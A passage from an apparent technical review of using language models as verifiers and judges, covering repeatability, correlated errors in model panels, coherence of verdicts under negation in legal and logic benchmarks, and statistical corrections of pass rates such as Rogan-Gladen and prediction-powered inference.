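| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.72 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 models that took the retest, but it chose the response in its favoured position in about 69% of comparisons. On JudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed 37% of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable on the easier set, but its JudgeBench verdicts were correct far more often than Qwen 3 8B's. Good models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 can also be repeatable, so a high retest figure doesn't distinguish them from a model with a consistent bias.

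A model's scores for single texts, which have no first or second position, can also be consistent without matching human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had the small model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 answers three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers, but the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human ratings, even though the human raters agreed closely with each other.

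### How many votes a panel is worth

If one model repeats most of its errors when asked the same question again, voting across a panel of different models may help more. The benefit shrinks the more often the models are wrong on the same items, and it can be expressed as an effective number of votes.

Each verdict scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of that score, assumed equal for all k members, and r the average correlation between two members' scores.

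1. The variance of the sum of the scores is kv + k(k − 1)rv. The k members contribute v each, and their k(k − 1) ordered pairs contribute rv each.
2. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k.
3. An average of n independent scores would have variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine votes count as nine independent votes when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. As k grows, the number of equivalent independent votes approaches 1/r, so a panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 never counts as more than two. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often each member is right.

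The formula also applies to repeated calls of one model. In the invented case above, two calls would both be wrong on 7.65% of the constraints, compared with 0.72% if their errors were independent. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.89, so three calls are equivalent to 1.08 independent votes.

Real models can be even more consistent in their errors. Yang and colleagues sampled each model several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of misleading comparisons. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.944–0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664–0.706 for the MiniMax models. Five votes are therefore equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.37 for MiniMax. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Peng and colleagues also found diminishing returns from repeated votes on RuVerBench.

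Yang and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of these repeated votes in two ways. When they treated the votes as independent, their predictions for LLMBar were typically off by 7.8 points. The error fell to 0.8 points when they let the chance of a correct verdict vary between items, by an amount set by the measured correlation.

### Nine models on ChaosNLI

Kohli applied the formula to the nine-model panel that matched the human majority on 72.0% of 1,000 MNLI items. The models come from seven developers, but the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

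9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's best member, Qwen3-32B, did almost as well alone as the panel did, at 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the panel's predicted result was about 94%.

On two other parts of ChaosNLI, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. This comparison somewhat understates the value of a panel, because a developer needs reference labels to know which member is best. A developer who picked a member at random would have scored 67.5% on average on the MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel.

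Mixing models from different developers hardly helped, because their correlation was only about 0.05 lower than that between models from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some of the shared errors may reflect contested labels, since people often disagree on these items. Ambiguity does not explain most of them, though, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

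The nine models are older, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, but the problem persists in newer models, at least on rubric criteria. The low-cost 2026 models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated nearly all of one classifier's most confident errors. The same developers' more expensive models still repeated 94.8% of them, compared with the 52.0% expected if the errors were independent. A typical panel of judges never did significantly better than the best single judge. Most of these criteria used graded scales, so a panel might do somewhat better on yes/no constraints.

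Panels can still bring small gains. In SLR-Eval, the panel's rate of agreement with the human reviewers was about one percentage point higher than a single verdict's.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote counts every member equally, so weighting members by their accuracy might give better verdicts. The standard way to do this without reference labels comes from Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on human observers. It takes the majority verdicts as a first guess at the truth, estimates each member's error rates against that guess, gives more weight to the members that seem accurate, and repeats until the results stop changing.

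The method assumes that members make independent errors given the correct answer. If five of nine members share a bias, their agreement makes them seem accurate, so the method gives them more weight. On the MNLI items, Kohli found that this method scored 70.7%, below the simple majority's 72.0%. Weighting members by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2%. Across four test sets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one.

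Other methods try to model the shared errors directly. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each member's score as the product of the text's true quality and of other shared influences, such as a liking for long answers. The version of their method for continuous scores has four steps:

1. Compute how each pair of members' scores is related once the scores of all the other members are taken into account.
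2. Split this pattern into direct links between a few members and broad influences that affect many of them.
3. Treat the strongest broad influence as quality and the others as distortions.
4. Weight each member by how strongly quality affects its scores.

For yes/no verdicts, the method instead sorts the members into three groups that are independent once quality and the distortions are fixed, and uses how the groups' verdicts vary together. Across 12 test sets, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. That best-case reduction would lower a majority vote's error rate from 20% to 14.6%, but the typical reduction is smaller.

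Most of the risk is in step 3. If length affects all members' verdicts more than quality does, it is the strongest shared influence, and the method will reward longer answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality when this may happen. Kohli argues that no weighting can make up for votes with so little independent information, although Kohli didn't test CARE. On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, no member gave the human majority's label, so no choice among their verdicts could have matched it.

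### Whether disagreement points to the wrong verdicts

Even when voting doesn't correct an error, disagreement between repeated calls might show a developer which verdicts to send to a person, but it finds only the errors that vary from call to call. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was wrong on about 116 of the 653 constraints in MCJudgeBench, but its verdict changed across five runs on only 19. Even if it was wrong on all 19, checking for disagreement would have missed more than 80% of its errors. This is a rough estimate, because the error count comes from a separate run at temperature 0.

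Disagreement between different models is more informative. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the others. Checking by hand every item on which the models disagreed would catch about 90% of the majority's errors, but they disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank a panel's verdicts by risk with a score called SCUR, which needs no reference labels. SCUR combines three signs of risk: an average panel probability close to 50%, a member's probability that differs from what the other members' answers would predict, and probabilities that change when the question changes form. The table gives the panel's error rate on all items and on the safest half under each ranking.

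| Test set | All items | Safest half by vote split | Safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

Much of SCUR's advantage over counting votes comes from using probabilities. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can detect made-up content, ranking items by how close the panel's average probability is to 50% gives an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 7.9% for SCUR. The figures for LLMEval² are based on only 40 test items per trial.

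SCUR can also flag some errors on which the whole panel agrees. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every member chose the wrong response, but SCUR rated the item as very risky because the members' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the two responses. A developer with a panel of verifiers could test yes/no verdicts for similar sensitivity by rewording the question. Only a check against human labels could reveal an error that all the models share and that persists through every rewording.

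## Whether verdicts on a statement and its negation are compatible

A verifier should give the same verdict when a constraint is reworded and the opposite verdict when it is negated. Its verdicts on related statements are *coherent* if they could all be right at once. Testing for coherence requires no reference labels, because at least one of two incompatible verdicts must be wrong.

### What coherence requires

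Let p(A) be the probability a verifier gives to statement A. Three rules cover most cases.

1. *Negation.* p(A) and p(not A) should add up to 1, and the verifier should not accept both statements. If it gives 0.8 to "the text avoids the letter 'e'", it should give 0.2 to "the text contains the letter 'e'".
2. *Conjunction.* p(A and B) should not be higher than p(A) or p(B).
3. *Consequence.* If A implies B, p(B) should be at least as high as p(A). A verifier that accepts that a text has exactly two sentences should also accept that it has fewer than five.

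Under the conjunction rule, a verifier that accepts "A and B" must also accept each part, but a verifier that accepts each part can still reject the whole. For example, if ten independent constraints each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten hold is only about 0.35.

The negation rule also depends on exactly what is negated. The caption about the woman wearing headphones establishes neither that she is listening to music nor that she isn't. A verifier that answers no when asked whether the caption establishes each statement is coherent, because saying that the caption doesn't establish a statement is different from saying that the statement is false.

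Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For the text about the pond and the fox, a verifier could give 0.9 to "avoids the letter 'e'" and 0.1 to "contains the letter 'e'". These add up to 1, but both verdicts are wrong. Conversely, an accurate verifier can be incoherent. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, an incoherent pair of verdicts contains one error, and a coherent pair contains none or two. So, over all the verdicts,

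error rate = (share of incoherent pairs) / 2 + (share of pairs with both verdicts wrong)

A coherence test gives only a minimum error rate. Suppose a verifier judges 100 statements and their negations, and is wrong on 10 statements and on the negations of 10 others. It contradicts itself on 20 pairs, so at least 20 of its 200 verdicts must be wrong. That minimum of 10% is also its actual error rate. If a verifier is instead wrong on 30 statements and on the negations of the same 30, it never contradicts itself, so the minimum is zero even though it is only 70% accurate.

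### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested coherence on 138 short insurance disputes in *Prompting from the bench*. Each item consists of a definition from a policy, a description of a loss and the question of whether the policy covers it. The items and human answers come from *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* by Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, who asked 1,338 native English speakers in the United States and collected about 30 answers of yes, no or "can't decide" for each item.

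Purushothama and colleagues put each item to 15 models in nine forms and read each verdict from the probabilities at the first token. The nine forms are versions of the same question, but the word that means "covered" varies. The last column of the table shows how often a form's verdict differed from the majority verdict of the nine forms, out of 2,070 combinations of model and item. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

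| Question, shortened | Answer meaning "covered" | In the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
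| A: covered. B: not covered. | A | 39% |
| A: not covered. B: covered. | B | 24% |

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and item had the same verdict in all nine forms. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce about eight, although the models were not answering at random. Many favoured one word whatever the question, and a model that always answers yes would call John covered in four of the seven yes/no forms and not covered in the other three. With the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 items, and three of those six gave it on all 138.

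Changing "agree that he is covered" to "agree that he is not covered" would not alter a coherent model's share of "covered" verdicts. The effect of this change is clearest in the two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, where it shifted the share by 44 percentage points in the base model and by 46 in the version trained to follow instructions.

Agreement across all nine forms is a strict standard, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with a negative statement is hard for people too. The human respondents answered only one form of the question, so their consistency across the nine is unknown. But the difficult forms explain only part of the disagreement, since the models were unanimous on only 33% of items even without the four forms that most often produced minority verdicts. GPT-4 was the most coherent model, with at least eight matching verdicts on 68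 of the 138 items.

Purushothama and colleagues tested how well a model's probabilities predicted the share of people who answered "covered". They report R², the share of the variation between items that a straight-line fit explains. GPT-4 did best with the plain question, at 0.60 (a correlation of about 0.77). The instruction-trained Llama model reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. With one of the negated questions, however, the Llama model's probability of "covered" tended to be higher when fewer people thought the loss was covered.

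With the best cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities matched the human majority on 83% of items, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is slightly too high as an estimate of GPT-4's accuracy, because the cut-off was chosen using the human answers. However, a majority of about 30 people is an uncertain label when opinion is close to evenly split.

Some of the errors were on items where people largely agreed. In one item, an insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered".

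### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

These results matter for the debate over using language models to interpret legal texts. American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the parties disputed whether "landscaping" includes installing an in-ground trampoline. The appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and discussed their answers in a separate 2024 opinion. He argued that because models learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads, they can help predict how "ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases in ordinary life". In a later case he described them more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

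Hoffman and Arbel made a similar case in *Generative interpretation* (2024), and argued that the method need not be perfect if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. The alternatives have weaknesses. Judges often rely on their own intuition, and Waldon and colleagues found that people overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams proposed using the spread of a model's answers, because it is more useful evidence than a single best answer. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times whether objects such as a bicycle or a skateboard count as a "vehicle".

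Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that models are not reliable enough, and that even a reliable answer might not measure what ordinary people understand. Purushothama and colleagues say that a model may draw more on what people write about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. They also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party tries different wordings until the model gives the answer it wants. A 44-point shift from one change of wording would make this easy. According to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*, Newsom himself noticed that entering the same prompt twice produced slightly different answers.

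The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that answers depended heavily on the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which supports courts' use of models, objects that Choi reports how much the answers spread, when a court needs to know how often the final verdict flips. It also argues that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so courts can tell when to be sceptical. The insurance study measured flips and found them very common. But 14 of its 15 models had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots a judge would use today.

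A follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar items with new human answers. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not correlate well enough with people's. This suggests that better models may become coherent without matching the judgments of ordinary readers.

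Whether the remaining mismatch disqualifies a model depends on what the model is compared with. Eric Martínez, in a separate study of words from decided American cases, found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of items, and concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues see a similar error rate as a reason for caution, because the model doesn't reliably indicate which of its answers are wrong. Both views are reasonable, since an error rate of about one in five may be acceptable in one piece of evidence among several, but not in a tool that decides the case on its own.

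Research on broader legal judgements also gives mixed results. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models reproduced the direction of people's judgements about negligence, consent and contracts but often exaggerated or understated the effects. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were broadly similar to people's, but the models' answers varied less and were more favourable to governments and corporations. The smaller variation is a problem for Engel and McAdams's proposal, because 100 replies from a model may vary much less than replies from 100 people. The lean towards corporations would matter in a dispute between a policyholder and an insurer.

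### Whether a conclusion holds, and whether it fails

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests coherence on short logical inferences, whose validity is mostly settled, whereas disputes over insurance rarely have one clearly correct answer. It has 14,320 prompts built from 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One valid pattern goes from "Savir must be at the party" to "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". An invalid one goes from "Savir might be at the party" to the same conclusion.

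Each prompt asks either whether the conclusion holds ("Is it true that...?") or whether it fails ("Is it false that...?"). A model that always answers yes is therefore right on half of the combinations. To expose this, the benchmark averages accuracy separately over questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct, and reports the lower average as the *competence floor*. Always answering yes gives a floor of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

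The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 29 models, with the answer that the benchmark counts as correct in brackets.

| Model | Valid: holds? (yes) | Valid: fails? (no) | Invalid: holds? (no) | Invalid: fails? (yes) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 57.0 |
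| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3 | 8.7 | 34.9 | 94.2 | 21.8 |

Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. DeepSeek-R1 32B was clearly incoherent, usually answering yes both when asked whether a valid conclusion holds and when asked whether it fails. A general tendency to answer yes would produce this pattern.

The low scores of the stronger models in the fourth column are less convincing. The premise that Savir might be at the party doesn't settle whether he probably will be, just as the headphones caption leaves its question open. A careful reader could therefore answer no to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?", and the benchmark would mark the second answer wrong. The questions about whether a conclusion holds avoid this problem. On those alone, ten models score above 50% on both valid and invalid inferences, and Gemma 4 31B scores at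 least 97.7% on each. Many of the smaller models therefore do favour one answer, but the floor probably understates how well the best models reason.

The benchmark also tests conjunctions. If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, it must be probable that each of them will be. GPT-5.4-mini accepted this inference for the first person named in 23% of cases and for the second in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B always accepted it.

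The reverse inference is invalid. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this inference 96% of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 56% of the time when it concerned one person attending an event and giving a presentation there. People who give presentations usually attend the event, so the conclusion is more plausible in the second case. The model may have judged whether the conclusion was likely rather than whether it followed from the premises.

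These benchmark results are based only on each model's first answer token, with reasoning turned off or down wherever possible. Verifiers that reason before they answer may do better, as GPT-5 did on the insurance items.

### How a negated question can invite a yes

"Is it incorrect that Savir will probably be there?" and "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" have the same literal meaning. But English speakers often use the second form to seek agreement, as in "Is it not obvious?" Someone who answers yes to that question usually means that it is obvious.

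Across all models, accuracy on the benchmark was 52.3% with the wording "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid".

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" | Accuracy, "not correct" | Yes answers, "incorrect" | Yes answers, "not correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |

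An accuracy of 17.5% on a yes/no question is far too low to come from guessing. If the reference labels followed the agreement-seeking reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 82.5%, slightly more than its 78.5% with "incorrect". The strong models therefore seem to have understood the question as many people would, and answered it about as well as before. The same reading probably explains some of the fall to 29.2% with "Does it not follow that...?", but it can't explain all of it, because accuracy was 56.5% with "Is it not probable that...?", which could also invite a yes.

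Negated questions can be ambiguous, so a developer who tests a verifier with them can wrongly conclude that the model is inconsistent. Stating the opposite in positive words, such as "the text contains the letter 'e'", is safer than asking "Does the text not avoid the letter 'e'?"

Models can fail with negation even when the wording is clear. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", screened for grammar and ambiguity. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one, here "Madrid", in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models tested.

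Yoon and colleagues also examined how open models process the word "not". The word weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same type that the models tend to produce, such as "Paris". The weakening may be insufficient when the original answer has strong support, and the models did repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The questions required a new answer rather than a yes or no, so this is only indirect evidence about verifiers. But if verdicts depend on a similar process, a verifier might be least reliable on the negations of the statements it is most confident about.

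### Asking separately for support and refutation

Incoherence can also be useful, because it identifies claims on which a verdict is doubtful. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask a model both whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it, which they call bilateral evaluation. The next table shows the four main outcomes and their shares for three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) on two sets of 400 claims, half of them true.

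| Can verify? | Can refute? | Meaning | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA (general facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | Reject | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| No | No | Gap in knowledge | 11.0% | 10.6% |

A fifth outcome, an unreadable answer, never occurred. Only "yes" to both questions is incoherent. "No" to both can be right, as when a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

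Models differed in whether they produced more contradictions or more gaps. In one test on SimpleQA, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of claims and almost never left a gap, where a model neither verifies nor refutes a claim. Claude models contradicted themselves on 19.6% of claims and left a gap on 30.4%.

The system gives a verdict only in the first two rows of the table and otherwise abstains. Averaged over larger and smaller models and both test sets, macro-F1 was 0.062 higher than with a single true-or-false question, but the share of claims that received a verdict fell by 45.6 percentage points. Asking two questions also took about twice as much time and as many tokens. For the larger models on GPQA, macro-F1 rose from 0.633 to 0.699, while the system abstained on 41% of claims. If one treats macro-F1 as accuracy, which is roughly right for a balanced test, wrong verdicts per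 100 claims fell from about 37 to 18, and right ones from about 63 to 41.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is and who handles the unanswered claims. The gain is also smaller than it may look, because the single question had to cover hard claims that bilateral evaluation could skip. Any method that abstains on hard claims should be more accurate on the rest, so the comparison does not show that asking two questions is better than, for example, abstaining when the model's probability for a claim is close to 50%. The models also judged these claims from memory, and checking a constraint against a supplied text may produce a different mix of contradictions and gaps.

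### Reasoning with contradictory verdicts

Contradictory verdicts are a serious problem for a program that draws further conclusions from them, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a program holds both "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive". From the first, it can infer "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese". Since the second rules out the first half of that sentence, the program can conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

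Allen and colleagues use a logic that blocks this argument by recording support and refutation separately. Negating a statement swaps the two. "A and B" is supported if both parts are, and refuted if either part is. Because the two are recorded separately, a refutation of "Valium is addictive" doesn't cancel the support for it. "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" can therefore hold because its first half is supported, without implying anything about the moon.

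They demonstrated this with a small medical database, which contained 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong. One case went as follows:

1. The database held the false rule that all benzodiazepines are nonaddictive, and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine.
2. The program inferred that Valium is nonaddictive.
3. It asked GPT-4o three times whether it could verify this and three times whether it could refute it, and took the majority answer to each question. GPT-4o could not verify the claim but could refute it.
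4. The program stored the refutation beside the inference, flagged the contradiction and continued.

The program inferred 712 statements and found 92 contradictions, including 25 claims that an opioid is nonaddictive and 11 that a beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma. It also reported two gaps, one for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, whose truth depends on the patient. In the cases that Allen and colleagues describe, the contradiction is between the database and GPT-4o, so the method mainly found bad rules. The 92 contradictions don't show how many errors the program would miss in a real database, where the mistakes are likely to be subtler than calling opioids nonaddictive.

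Allen and colleagues prove that their system is *sound* and *complete*, meaning that it can derive all the statements that follow from the premises in this logic, and only those. The proof does not depend on whether the model's verdicts are correct, and would hold even if the model answered at random. It does assume that the wording sent to the model faithfully expresses the logical statement, and that each verdict stays fixed. The program keeps verdicts fixed by storing the first result for each statement and reusing it, so a wrong verdict also remains until someone clears it.

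The proof also does not make verdicts on differently worded opposites coherent. The program treats "addictive" and "nonaddictive" as two unrelated labels. If the model verified both for the same drug and refuted neither, the program would detect a contradiction only if someone had added a rule that the two labels exclude each other.

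## Estimating pass rates and setting thresholds with an imperfect verifier

Someone who only wants a pass rate could tolerate wrong verdicts if the false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. Usually they don't. If one collects the terms that contain the true rate, the formula that Jain and colleagues used to estimate the share of valid comments on student programs becomes

observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

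where J is Youden's J. For the example verifier, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.40, this is 60% plus 0.36 times the true rate.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 78.0% |
| 85% | 90.6% |
| 93.75% | 93.75% |
| 95% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

The verifier overstates low pass rates and understates very high ones. It also shrinks every difference between models to J times its true size. The observed gap between a model that satisfies 95% of its constraints and one that satisfies 85% is 3.6 points instead of 10. Detecting this difference takes about six times as many constraints as it would with perfect labels.

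### Undoing the distortion

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

For an observed rate of 90.6%, this gives (0.906 − 0.60)/0.36 = 0.85. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

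Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. With a J of 0.36, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 2.8 points in the corrected rate. With a J of 0.05, it becomes 20 points, and with a J of zero, correction is impossible because the observed rate doesn't depend on the true one. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity also affect the corrected rate. If a developer estimates the example verifier's sensitivity as 0.93 instead of 0.96, the corrected rate is 92.7% instead of 85%.

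In practice, those two rates have to come from a *calibration set*, a sample of constraints that both people and the verifier have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in the interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n verdicts, θ is the true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of violated and satisfied constraints in the calibration set. Suppose the example verifier judges 1,000 constraints, and people label another 200 and find 30 violated. The corrected rate is then 85%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±11.3 points. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be ±10.1 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

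Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many violated and how many satisfied constraints to label. For the example verifier, their rule gives about 57 violated and 143 satisfied constraints, which narrows the margin to ±10.5 points. But a developer often can't tell which constraints are violated until someone has labelled them.

### Prediction-powered inference

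*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the verifier's average error directly, without using the two error rates. If people accept 170 of the 200 labelled constraints and the verifier accepts 181, the verifier overstates the pass rate on those constraints by 5.5 points. Subtracting this from the verifier's 90.6% pass rate on the other 1,000 constraints gives an estimate of 85.1%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate and adds a weighted adjustment:

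estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (verifier's rate on unlabelled items − verifier's rate on labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the verifier out. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, about 0.45 in the example. The next table compares the methods on this invented case.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
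| Raw verdicts | 90.6% | ±1.8 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 85% | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 85% | ±11.3 points |
| PPI | 85% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 85% | ±4.5 points |

The raw verdicts give the narrowest interval, but it doesn't contain the true rate. Rogan-Gladen does much worse than using the 200 labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the verifier's error rates and ignores that 170 of the 200 were satisfied.

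*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI never has a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that PPI++ has the lowest variance achievable from yes/no verdicts in this set-up. PPI is also unbiased with any number of labels, whereas Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased in the paper's simulations when people labelled only about 20 items. On real comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with three other models, where people had labelled a tenth of the data, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

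Rogan-Gladen's calibration set can be reused when the pass rate changes. Suppose a developer measures the example verifier's errors on a model with a true rate of 85%, then uses them to correct the observed rate of a new model whose true rate is 95%. PPI subtracts the old error of 5.6 points from the observed 94.2% and gives 88.6%. Rogan-Gladen gives 95%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many constraints are satisfied. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and it makes sense when pass rates change often and new labels are expensive.

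They also work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone, assuming unlimited model verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true pass rate is 50%, and at least 91% when it is 85%. None of the seven models they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons. GPT-5.4 would also be accurate enough at a pass rate of 85%, given the error rates it had in the Gandalf verifier on banking files.

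### Whether a verifier errs equally on every model

Reusing a calibration set assumes that the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model it grades. This assumption can be false. Suppose a verifier grades answers to 100 yes/no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The verifier marks the extra right answers as wrong and accepts the wrong answers that match its own. It therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, when A's true score is 85% and B's is 95%.

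In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the verifier does. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, but using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key still badly distorted the ranking of ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Even a verifier that agrees with the reference labels on 85% of items can misstate a model's pass rate by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models whose pass rates differ by more than 30 points.

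Fiedler (2026) found a reversal on real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Mistral Large then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

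| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
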